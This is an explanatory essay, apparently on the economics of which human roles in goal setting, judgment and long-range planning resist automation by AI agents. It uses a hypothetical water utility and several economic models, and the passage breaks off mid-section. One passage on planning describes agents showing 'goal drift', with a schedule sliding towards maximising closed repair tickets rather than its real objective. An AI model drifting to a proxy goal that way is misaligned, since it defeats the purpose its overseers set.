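# Which human roles in goal setting and long-range planning resist automation by agentic AI

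## The human part in work done with AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal someone gives it, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor, without needing a new instruction for each step. Companies and laboratories now give agents whole pieces of work. In the usual account, people still set the goals, decide priorities, supply the guiding ideas and make the long-term plans. Whether this account is right, and for how long, is an open question. OpenAI's next stated target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things when they say a role resists automation.

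### Agents, chatbots and the loop

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, uses investing to show how agents differ from chatbots. Asked about investing, a chatbot will describe a few strategies, while an agent built on the same language model can also place the trades. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a cycle, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent looking into burst water pipes might query the repair records, find that half of them lack a date, look for the dates in old invoices without being told to, and then query again. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) includes this freedom to choose its own steps in its definition of an agent, which performs tasks on someone's behalf by designing its own workflow.

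The terms "agent" and "agentic AI" have no settled meaning. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. A note on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. The wider use is adequate for discussing what stays with people, since a person can direct one agent or fifty. The source of the goal matters more. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates delegated agents, which act on a task instruction, from autonomous ones, which have goals of their own. By this distinction, a coding agent is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous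 because nobody gives it instructions.

A "human in the loop" is a person who directs, approves or checks what an automated system does. Directing comes at the start, approving at points along the way, and checking at the end. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research in nearly the same way. It distinguishes carrying out the work from reviewing it and from making the decisions. Decisions are either "direction-setting" (which questions to investigate, which experiments to run) or "authorization" (whether to take steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong). Review covers an agent's goals and plans as well as its finished work. A person can perform one of these functions without the others, but someone who approves without checking contributes little beyond a formal sign-off.

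*How are AI agents used?* argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. The same agent could run unattended for a day or pause for a person before every purchase. So a person's involvement does not by itself show that the agent needed it.

### Four capacities at a water utility

A hypothetical water utility has $100 million to spend over the next ten years and more old pipe than that money can replace.

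Goal setting means deciding what to achieve and what will count as done. The utility can aim for fewer outages or for lower bills, but it cannot maximize both. "Fewer outages" is still too vague to be a goal, because it could mean fewer bursts, fewer hours without water, or fewer households that lose their supply for more than a day, and each would direct the money to different streets. An agent could collect other utilities' targets, work out what each would add to a monthly bill, and draft a dozen candidate goals in a morning. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as weak at forming goals and dependent on outside instructions. The methods it reviews mostly find subgoals. For example, an agent told to cut outage hours by a third may decide to fix the valves first. The paper is a literature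 survey, though, and systems that have only been given goals provide little evidence about whether they could propose good ones.

Value judgment means deciding how much one outcome is worth against another, and to whom. Suppose a million dollars spent in the dense Harbour district spares 300 households an outage each year, while the same amount spent in Hillside spares only 100, but Hillside's outages last for days. Harbour goes first if every household's outage counts the same, and Hillside goes first if the board thinks an outage there is more than three times as bad. An agent can calculate that threshold, and it can estimate a weight from customer surveys or the board's past decisions. But relying on past decisions is itself a value judgment, because it assumes they treated Hillside fairly.

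Another question is why the pipes fail. Answering it starts with hypothesis generation, which means proposing an explanation or idea that is worth testing. Age is the obvious explanation, but an agent that reads twenty years of repair logs might notice that bursts cluster at night near two pumping stations, and propose that pressure surges damage the pipes when the pumps switch off. It might also propose forty other explanations within minutes, but testing one could take a season, so most of the difficulty is in deciding which ones are worth testing. Researchers call this kind of judgment research taste, meaning skill in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach.

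Long-range planning means choosing and revising a course of action whose results arrive months or years later. The utility has to decide which pipes to replace in year one and which in year eight, what to postpone until road works open the street anyway, and how much money to keep in reserve. An agent could produce a schedule in an afternoon and redo it after every burst. Akinrele and colleagues report that current systems write plausible plans but often fail to keep them consistent or within their constraints over long stretches, and that agents are prone to "goal drift", a gradual departure from the original objective. At the utility, a schedule meant to cut outage hours might, after three years of quarterly revisions, end up maximising the number of closed repair tickets. Inside Privacy reports that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also judged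 that agents could not yet do the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. That report appeared in February 2026, so it describes an earlier generation of agents. Even with newer agents, a ten-year plan can't be fully checked until year ten, after the money has been spent.

The four capacities do not follow a fixed order. If the pressure-surge explanation is right, a cheap change to the pump controls prevents many of the bursts, and reducing outages conflicts less with keeping bills low. The board may then want a different goal. Whoever supplies the explanations therefore has some influence over the goals, without having been given the right to set them.

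### What "resist" can mean

A role may stay with people because machines do it worse. The utility keeps its human planner because the agent's schedules send two crews to the same street. Most tests of AI systems measure resistance to automation in this sense, and their results go out of date. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, recounts how economists once held that machines could take over "routine" tasks, whose rules people can spell out, but not tasks that rest on tacit knowledge. They thought medical diagnosis was safe for this reason. Systems now diagnose many conditions as accurately as doctors do, using different methods, such as matching a photograph against thousands of earlier cases. Susskind concludes that it is a mistake to draw fixed lines and better to assume that machines will take on more tasks slowly and unpredictably. The failure of earlier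 lines is a good reason to distrust any claim of a permanent limit, but it is little help in predicting when a particular role will be automated.

People may also keep a role because they are still worth employing for it, even where the machine is better. This follows from comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one job a worker gives up to do another. Suppose that in an hour an agent can screen 60 pipe records or write 6 letters to customers, and an engineer can screen 2 records or write 1 letter. The agent is better at both, but it gives up 10 records for each letter it writes, while the engineer gives up only 2. If agent time is scarce, the utility therefore gets more done when the engineer writes letters. But an hour of the engineer's letters replaces only a sixth of an agent-hour, so if an agent-hour costs 30 dollars, the engineer's hour is worth 5. Susskind likewise warns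 that although it can be efficient to leave tasks to people, no economic law guarantees that those tasks will pay a living wage. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the tasks left to people will include setting goals, and in this example the engineer's task is writing letters.

Economists discuss the same matter in terms of complements, which become more valuable when the machine improves, and substitutes, which become less valuable. When an agent gets better at forecasting failures, the manager who knows what to do with a forecast becomes more valuable, and the analyst who used to make forecasts by hand becomes less valuable. Andy Fitch, interviewing Susskind for the Los Angeles Review of Books, asked whether this complementary effect, which has created new work for people for centuries, might now weaken because machines take the new work as well. A role can stop being a complement,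 as the manager's would if the agent also chose well what to do with its forecasts.

Some acts count only because of who performs them. A ballot filled in by a well-informed neighbour is not your vote, even if it names the candidate you would have chosen. An agent could write the utility's resolution to raise bills exactly as the board would have written it, but the resolution would not bind anyone until the board adopted it. Susskind calls such cases "moral limits". People hold that a human being should pass sentence in court or pull the trigger because only a person has the capacity for moral judgment, can bear the responsibility, or stands in solidarity with the person judged. He distinguishes these from "preference limits", where people simply prefer that a human do the work, as with a tailored suit, but grants that the distinction is often unclear.

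How long such a limit on automation lasts depends on why people want a human to decide. If they want a human judge partly because human judges reach better verdicts, a good enough machine will eventually outweigh the objection. Better machines won't weaken an objection that has nothing to do with the quality of the verdict. Even if the objection persists, a board may keep only what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, the effective control over decisions, moves to whatever drew up the options.

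Chess shows that people can still be paid for a task that machines do better, even when human help may no longer improve the machine's performance. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For a while afterwards, Kasparov and others argued that a person working with a machine would beat a machine alone. According to Susskind, that argument weakened in 2017, when the program AlphaZero trained against itself for a day and then beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Yet professional chess has flourished because audiences want to watch people play.

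The utility's planner may be in the opposite position, doing better than the agent for now in a role where no customer cares who orders the replacements. That role could vanish soon after the agent improves. The board's vote on bills might stay human for a century, but it would take a few people only ten minutes a year. In other work, machines already perform better, but people keep the job because they are cheaper. Susskind's example is robots that fold laundry more productively than a cleaner but cost far too much. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an agent's decision would bind anyone, and a survey in which people ask for human judges doesn't show that human judges are better. A wage can reflect the price of computing as much as the worker's skill.

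Studies do not always separate how much human involvement a task needs from how much workers want. Shao and colleagues rate tasks on a "Human Agency Scale" that describes performance. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 an equal partnership outperforms either side, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. They asked workers how much collaboration a task would need to be completed effectively, but they call the answers the workers' "desired" level of involvement. Someone who answers H5 may be reporting that agents are bad at the task. Their separate question about how much workers would want an AI system to do a task that it could do completely comes closer to measuring what workers want.

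### Choosing and doing in AI research

Attempts to separate choosing from doing are most detailed in AI research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own agent use by the same scheme, defines "decide" as choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications, "build" covers code and datasets, and "run" covers training, testing and serving models.

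Epoch AI modelled its list of more than sixty AI research tasks on the US government's database of occupations, which economists use to track automation. The database itself is far too coarse for this purpose. Its closest entry to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything such a person does. Epoch AI splits a task whenever machines would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and makes finer divisions where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

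They also score each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They call these scores subjective. A task may score 4 either because the agent is not reliable enough for 5 or because the company requires a person's approval, and the score doesn't show which. People also make decisions outside the "decide" phase. Watching a training run counts as "run", for example, but the person watching may have to make the possibly expensive decision to stop a bad one.

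Counting hours would hide much of the human part in research. In interviews for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time, but both are crucial. The researchers expected engineering to be easier to automate than idea generation. That forecast is old by the field's standards and rests on a handful of interviews. Even if it is wrong, agents could take over most of the hours in a research project and leave nearly all the choices to people. Once implementation takes only an afternoon, choosing the hypothesis is no longer the quick part, and experiments have to wait for whoever chooses it.

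## Economic models that treat human judgment as the scarce input

Three economists at the University of Toronto have studied for several years which human skills complement AI and which are substitutes for it, and they broadly conclude that judgment is a complement. This conclusion follows from their assumptions by fairly simple algebra, so the dispute is mostly about the assumptions, especially whether judgment will remain a human task.

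### Predicting what will happen and knowing what it is worth

A decision involves possible actions, possible states of the world, and a payoff for each action in each state. Machine learning helps predict the state. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and treat recent AI as a steep fall in the cost of prediction. In their model, someone has to spend time working out what an action would be worth in a given state, which they call judgment, whereas textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as given.

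Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose its software puts the chance of fraud at 5 per cent on a payment of $200, so the expected loss from approving is $10. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank $5 in goodwill, the expected loss from refusing is $4.75, and the bank should refuse. If turning the customer away costs $15, the expected loss from refusing is $14.25, and the bank should approve. The fraud forecast is the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on the cost of offending a customer. Likewise, a machine might put the chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant at 33.3 per cent, and someone still has to weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether a radiologist, another physician or a person in a new occupation will make that judgment.

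In their basic model, cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable. A person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse, depending on the state of the world. Perfect prediction has no value by itself here, because someone who knows the state but not the risky action's payoff in it will still choose the safe action. Without a prediction, though, a person may waste effort thinking about a state that never occurs. A prediction lets them think only about the state they will face, so careful thought is useful more often as machines predict more states.

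This complementarity holds only when judgment is neither too slow nor too quick. Better prediction doesn't help if judgment is so slow that nobody would wait for it. If judgment is so quick that a person would think through both states even without a forecast, then thinking faster helps that person more than it helps someone with a forecast, and prediction and judgment become substitutes.

The value of judgment also depends on whether it finds hidden opportunities or hidden problems. In the water utility example, suppose replacing a pipe is worth 10, while a new lining method is worth 16 in stable soil and 0 in shifting soil, with both soils equally likely. The lining averages 8, so the utility replaces the pipe. If an engineer notices that the lining has a hidden benefit worth 8 in stable soil, its average rises to 12 and the utility chooses it instead. But if software can predict that the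 soil is stable, the utility will choose the lining whether or not anyone notices the benefit. An engineer who notices a hidden cost of 8 would then change the decision, because the lining would be worth only 8 and the utility would go back to replacing the pipe. Better prediction therefore makes noticing opportunities less useful and noticing problems more useful. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) prove this in general in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They also find that, for someone equally good at noticing both, better prediction raises the value of judgment only if the risky option's possible loss, relative to the safe option, is more than twice its possible gain. Here the loss is 10 and the gain is 6, so such an engineer's judgment loses value overall.

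People may also choose not to use judgment that they have. In the same 2018 model, a person who monitors more kinds of decision gets worse at each one, so the best policy is to concentrate on decisions where judgment matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that a person's input would have improved. The person keeps formal authority over every decision, but the machine has real authority over those the person doesn't monitor. If high-stakes situations become more common, the person should leave even more of the other decisions to the machine.

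In the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, because somebody already knows the best action and can program it. Machines can also handle the rarest and most obscure ones, where nobody can do better than a standard default. Human judgment is useful in between, where a prediction is available but no one has yet settled what to do about it, so the decisions left to people aren't necessarily the hardest. Once people make those decisions regularly, others can study and program them too.

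### Noticing the next improvement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish two kinds of judgment in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see that something could be started or improved, and payoff judgment is the ability to know which action to take once the situation is clear.

Consider a designer improving a product. In each round she notices a possible improvement with probability γ. If she does, she carries it out for a net gain of M, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort, and then gets another round with the same prospects. If she notices nothing, the work ends. Call the expected value of the whole process V. With probability γ she receives M and is back where she started, with a process worth V still ahead of her, so

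V = γ(M + V).

Moving the terms in V to one side gives V(1 − γ) = γM, and therefore

V = γM/(1 − γ).

The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the number of improvements she can expect to make. It is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 9 when γ is 0.9. Suppose a design program raises M from 10 to 20. The value of the first designer's work rises by 10, from 10 to 20, and the value of the second's rises by 90, from 90 to 180. The program also makes better judgment more valuable. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 to the value of the work without the program and 10 with it.

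However, both designers have doubled their output, so measuring percentage gains would show no difference between them. The better designer was nine times as productive as the other before the program arrived and still is. Opportunity judgment is a complement in the sense that the absolute gap in output grows, from 80 to 160.

The program replaces skill in execution. It makes effort more productive or easier to supply, so the designer is better off while putting less effort into each improvement. The result for opportunity judgment still holds in the fuller version of the model, which discounts later gains and makes opportunities rarer over time.

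The size of the effect depends on numbers nobody has measured. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the expected number of improvements from 9 to 19, so a small error in estimating someone's judgment produces a very large error in estimating its value. The model also assigns late improvements the same value as early ones, before discounting, although in most projects the big improvements run out first.

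"Opportunity judgment" is narrower in the 2025 model than the phrase suggests. It doesn't include goal setting, because what counts as an improvement is fixed before the designer starts. It doesn't include planning either, because opportunities arise by chance and the designer chooses the same effort each time. Of the four human capacities, the model comes closest to hypothesis generation, since γ is the chance of noticing something worth trying. The result does not contradict the 2018 finding that better prediction makes spotting hidden opportunities less valuable, because that finding concerned unseen benefits of existing options rather than new things to do.

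### Knowing what to do with a better diagnosis

The authors illustrate payoff judgment with a physician who must diagnose a disease and then treat it. Let α be the probability that she knows a treatment for the disease she has diagnosed, and p the probability that the diagnosis is right. A correct treatment is worth C and a wrong one W, which is negative. If she knows no treatment, she does nothing and the payoff is zero. Her expected payoff is therefore α[pC + (1 − p)W], or, rearranged and with the cost of her effort subtracted,

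α[p(C − W) + W] − c(e).

Let C be 100 and W be −50. At an accuracy of 0.7, the expression in brackets equals 0.7 × 150 − 50 = 55. A diagnostic tool that raises accuracy to 0.9 increases the expression to 85. If effort stays the same, a physician with an α of 0.2 goes from 11 to 17 before effort costs, while one with an α of 0.8 goes from 44 to 68. The tool is worth four times as much to the second physician because the first can seldom act on its results. Agrawal and colleagues infer that hospitals should give such tools first to physicians with the knowledge and authority to act on a diagnosis.

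But people may change how much effort they make when they have a tool. A physician with a good tool may look less carefully at the scan, so her accuracy improves only if the tool adds more than her reduced effort takes away. Proposition 2 of the paper gives the exact condition: the tool is worth more to people with better payoff judgment only if they are more likely to succeed with the tool, after cutting back their effort, than without it.

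Complementarity fails under one of the paper's formulas. Suppose the chance of success is √(e + θ), where e is effort and θ is the tool's contribution, success is worth 200 to someone who can use it, and effort costs 100 per unit. A worker with payoff judgment α then maximises 200α√(e + θ) − 100e. An extra unit of effort brings in 100α/√(e + θ) and costs 100, so she stops when √(e + θ) equals α, whatever the tool contributes. With an α of 0.8 and no tool, she exerts 0.64 units of effort, succeeds 80 per cent of the time and nets 128 − 64 = 64. With a tool whose θ is 0.2, she cuts her effort to 0.44, succeeds just as often and nets 84. Someone with an α of 0.6 goes from 36 to 56. Both gain 20, all of it from saved effort, so better payoff judgment does not increase the gain from the tool. If people cut their effort even more than this, the tool would be worth less to those with good judgment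 than to those with poor judgment.

The claim that AI makes judgment more valuable holds more firmly for noticing what to do next than for knowing what to do with an answer.

### Who gains, and who takes control

Tools reduce inequality that comes from differences in execution skill, which they replace, and increase inequality that comes from differences in opportunity judgment, which they multiply. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use for wages, a tool gives a worker with half the skill twice the boost. If one improvement nets 100 for a skilled worker and 50 for a less skilled one, a tool that adds 25 for the skilled worker adds 50 for the other, and the gap halves from 50 to 25. But if two workers have equal skill and their opportunity judgment, γ, is 0.5 and 0.9, a tool that raises the value of each improvement from 100 to 125 widens the gap between them from 800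 to 1,000.

The paper concludes that inequality first falls as tools improve and later rises. This U-shape requires workers to differ considerably more in skill than in opportunity judgment; otherwise inequality rises from the start. If workers differ only in skill, the formula still produces a later rise, but only for tools so good that the least skilled worker's effort becomes negative, which is impossible. The part of the rise that makes economic sense therefore comes from differences in judgment.

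The paper uses the U-shape to reconcile evidence that computers widened wage gaps with many studies finding that AI narrows them within a single workplace. Newer call-centre staff and less experienced programmers gain most in these studies. On this reading, AI is still in the early phase. That could be right, but a curve that falls and then rises can fit either finding when nobody knows where a given technology sits on it. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article for the IMF's magazine, the same economists (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) were more cautious, saying only that AI could either reverse or worsen the inequality that technology has driven.

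Tools may also change who runs a project. Agrawal and colleagues model a team in which one specialist is better at finding opportunities and another at judging payoffs, and ask who should control the work. They argue that tools shrink differences in execution, so control should shift towards whoever has the better judgment. However, under the specific formulas they then try, the best choice of controller doesn't depend on the tool's quality. Their one historical case comes from research by Teodoridis. After Microsoft's Kinect gave scientists a cheap machine-vision tool, specialists in machine vision published less, and generalists who could see new uses for it benefited more.

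### Why the model resists full automation

In this model, an automated system uses judgment that somebody specified before the task began. It may therefore miss opportunities that a person who was present would have noticed, or fail to act on some of its results. Agrawal and colleagues represent this "flexibility gap" by multiplying the human values of γ and α by factors no greater than 1.

Small losses of opportunity judgment compound because a missed opportunity ends the process and forfeits all later improvements. If a person has a γ of 0.9 and the automated system catches nine-tenths of the opportunities she would, the system's γ is 0.81. Without discounting, the system can expect about 4.3 improvements, compared with her 9. To match her, it would have to earn about 2.1 times as much from each one, through lower costs or more reliable execution. If the person's γ were 0.5, a system that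 caught nine-tenths as many opportunities would have to earn only 1.2 times as much from each, so full automation is hardest to justify where the person it would replace has excellent judgment.

The paper draws what it calls a paradox from this. Better tools make the people who use them more productive. Full automation then has to outperform a more productive person, so progress in AI may lead to less automation. The paper cites Bessen's finding that cash machines increased the number of people working in retail banking, and notes that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its call switching.

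The paradox depends on improving the tool while leaving the automated system unchanged. If the same advances also narrow the flexibility gap or make automated work cheaper, the comparison can go either way. The model rules out a multiplier above 1 by definition, so the flexibility gap can close, but the system can never notice more opportunities than the person. Yet the formula V = γM/(1 − γ) doesn't require γ to describe a human, and an agent with a γ of 0.95 could expect 19 improvements to the person's 9.

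### Agents that bring their own judgment

Whether γ and α should stay human depends on whether AI can exercise judgment. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues stated that only humans can, because AI then had no way to infer what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. The assumption goes with the approach. Reviewing Gans's textbook on the microeconomics of AI, Kasy (2026), in *Review Microeconomics of AI*, notes that it models AI as a source of information and focuses throughout on human decision-makers. By 2025 the three economists had loosened their position in the introduction to the "bicycles" paper, which describes generative AI as providing aspects of both types of judgment. But in the paper's general model, γ and α remain traits of the worker, and the tool can only make success more likely or lower the cost of effort. In the paper's example of writing, the human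 author finds what to write about and decides whether the draft works, and AI reduces the effort in between.

The formula can be extended to an agent with its own γ. Suppose the agent notices an improvement with probability 0.9 and a person with probability 0.5. Alone, the agent can expect to make 9 improvements. If the person's insights are independent of the agent's, both miss an improvement only 5 per cent of the time, so the joint γ is 0.95 and the expected number rises to 19, ten more than the agent would make alone. The person adds none if she notices only what the agent also notices. Whether she is worth employing depends on how much her ideas differ from the agent's, and on what her time costs, as much as on how good her ideas are.

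Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents are absorbing the capacities that the "bicycles" model reserves for people. They write that an agent can already identify opportunities by searching through combinations of existing knowledge, and that one that can simulate the consequences of its actions will soon be able to work out what to do in each situation. They therefore treat the flexibility gap as one that shrinks whenever someone turns expert experience into data and reliable measures. In their own model, the scarce input is people's capacity to verify what agents have done.

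Their case combines an argument with a forecast, and they test neither. The part about payoffs also conflates two things that the 2019 chapter helps to separate. A simulation can show what an action will lead to, which the chapter calls prediction, but choosing the best action also requires knowing how good each result would be. However, the 2025 version of payoff judgment is open to the objection, because much of α is factual. An agent can look up which drug treats a disease, but how much nausea a patient would accept for another year of life depends on what the patient values. Even the bank's judgment is partly a forecast, since the bank could estimate the cost of an offended customer from records of who closed their accounts. As machines learn more of these facts, the remaining payoff judgment looks increasingly like value judgment.

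Catalini and colleagues leave roughly that remainder to people. They expect people to continue doing "intent arbitration", or settling conflicts between values that no stated objective captures, and working in situations so new that nobody can put odds on the outcomes. They expect the second domain to shrink. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini also advises individuals to move towards directing work with AI, exercising judgment and taking responsibility for the outcome. The two sides disagree more about how much judgment will be left to people than about whether people will still exercise it.

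The Toronto economists had anticipated part of the objection. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that each time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains data it can use to learn to predict the next intervention. They named three obstacles to this learning. Some events are too rare to learn from, some people will withhold private information, and workers who suspect that they are training their replacement have a reason to sabotage the training. At the utility, an agent could learn from thousands of routine repair decisions but would have few examples of a board choosing between two districts in a drought. The three economists do not appear to have replied directly to the 2026 paper. Catalini and colleagues cite an earlier model by the three economists, about "genius on demand", in which AI that can create knowledge displaces routine workers and pushes experts towards the edges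 of their fields.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that few studies measure execution, opportunity judgment and payoff judgment separately, so direct evidence is thin. The closest they find is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. ChatGPT helped weaker debaters express their arguments more clearly and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This pattern fits the model if clarity counts as execution and the rest as judgment, but the experiment did not measure judgment directly. Otis and colleagues found that AI business advice did not help the lowest-performing small firms in Kenya, and Tranchero found that data-driven predictions did more for innovation at companies with deeper knowledge of their field. In all three studies, a person decided what to do with the AI's help or advice.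 The results therefore support the claim that judgment complements a tool, but they can't show what happens when an agent chooses the next step itself. Records of how people work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come closer to that situation.

Newer work on machines as evaluators bears on payoff judgment. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026), a conceptual paper on the effects of cheap machine evaluation, cites a comparison by Addis and colleagues in which ChatGPT rated people's creative work about as consistently as expert judges did. Its scores differed systematically from theirs in level and spread, however, so the two were not interchangeable. The paper also reports Kohli's finding that nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. If agents' ideas overlap as much as those verdicts did, adding more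 agents will do little to raise the joint γ, and a person who thinks differently could be worth including even if she is the weaker judge. But Kohli's finding comes from evaluation tasks and may not carry over to noticing opportunities.

Some of the disagreement is about what "judgment" means. Hill contrasts Lovén, who expects competent-looking judgment to become abundant, with West and Cosimano, who expect judgment to become relatively scarce as prediction gets cheaper. Lovén uses the word for ranking, selecting and certifying, while West and Cosimano use it for accountable action when the uncertainty cannot be removed. Both could be right. A utility's agent could rank a thousand possible repairs overnight, but the utility would still have only one board to answer for the choice. Hill's own scheme distinguishes between scoring an option against a criterion, deciding which grounds matter,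 and authorising the organisation to act. The "bicycles" model has no variable for authorisation. In it, γ and α are valuable only for the output they produce, so an agent with higher values of both would be the better choice.

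## Economic models of bottlenecks and of checking machine work

Several economic models start from the fact that an agent that does most of a job still has to wait for whoever does the rest. In these models, a human task gains value simply because no machine does it yet, which leaves open what happens when one can. Unlike the model of opportunity judgment, they don't assume that people have a special ability.

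### Speeding up nine-tenths of a job

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors, gives the gain from speeding up part of a process. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a pipe survey at the water utility takes 100 hours, and an engineer spends 10 of them deciding which streets to examine and which readings to trust. An agent that does the other 90 hours of work ten times faster cuts the total to 19 hours, a 5.3-fold gain. An agent a hundred times faster cuts it to 10.9 hours, a 9.2-fold gain. Even an instantaneous agent leaves the engineer's 10 hours, so if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole job can get at most ten times faster. The engineer's share of the time rises from 10 per cent to 53 per cent with the first agent and 92 per cent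 with the second.

The law concerns only time, so it doesn't explain why the last tenth should stay human or predict what the engineer will earn. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that after automating 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans agrees in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this can happen. A lawyer freed from document review might spend the time on strategy, and better, cheaper advice might attract more clients. But there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how the tasks in a job affect one another and how much more of the service customers will buy.

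### Tasks whose qualities multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled production as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so that one bad task spoils the whole. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If four tasks each have a quality of 0.90 and a person raises one of them to 0.95, output rises by 0.05 × 0.90³, or about 0.036. If agents have already raised the other three tasks to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.05 × 0.99³, or about 0.049, which is a third more. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), makes the general point that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster increases the value of "the remaining human links".

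As the other three tasks are done better, the utility gains more from having the fourth done well, whether by a careful engineer or by an agent capable of it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's limited time to Kremer's model. Suppose an engineer has eight hours for four tasks, and each hour she spends on a task adds one unit to its quality. She gives each task two hours, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The utility then hands one task to an agent that achieves a quality of only 1, half of hers. She now has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, and output rises to about 19. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise a worker's income when machines take over part of her job. They conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how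 many workers AI will displace.

If the agent instead matches her original quality of 2 and takes three tasks, she can spend all eight hours on the fourth, and output reaches 64. Automating the fourth task too would return output to 16. The gain from keeping her depends on quality rising in proportion to hours, without limit. If her work stops improving after three hours, output with three automated tasks is only 24. Many decisions about goals probably have a similar limit, since a board that spends a month on a vote it could settle in a day is unlikely to choose thirty times better.

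The economist Alex Imas and a co-author point out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when workers become more productive, a firm needs fewer of them if prices fall and customers buy little more. They also explain why a firm gains more from automating a worker's last remaining task. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm still has to pay the worker if nineteen other tasks need her, but it saves her whole wage if that task is the only one left. A reader commenting on their essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal for whole economies, with demand for the remaining human work rising while automation is partial and falling once it is complete.

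A person can also lose a task she does better than the machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model jobs as sequences of steps and show that it can be cheapest to give AI an unbroken chain of steps, including some that people do better. Suppose an agent lists possible causes of pipe bursts, an engineer picks three to test, and the agent runs the simulations. If her picks are worth $500 more than the agent's but stopping to brief her and wait costs $800, the utility saves $300 by letting the agent pick. The agent would then take over a task that calls for research taste, even though the engineer has more of it. Demirer and colleagues report that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, although this may be because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

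*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. An engineer who reads repair logs may judge repairs better, so she might keep reading some of them even after an agent could do it. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more. People may keep doing the whole cluster for longer than they would if the tasks were unrelated, and then all of it may be automated at once.

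These bottlenecks may not last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that even when tasks are complements, the economy becomes fully automated in the limit if machines' productivity at each task grows without bound as data accumulate. Capital then flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, which hold back the rest. Goal setting may not meet this condition, because choices as rare as the board's in a drought may never provide enough data.

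### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy near that limit. He assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without bound. Even with AGI, using compute for some tasks may not be worth the cost.

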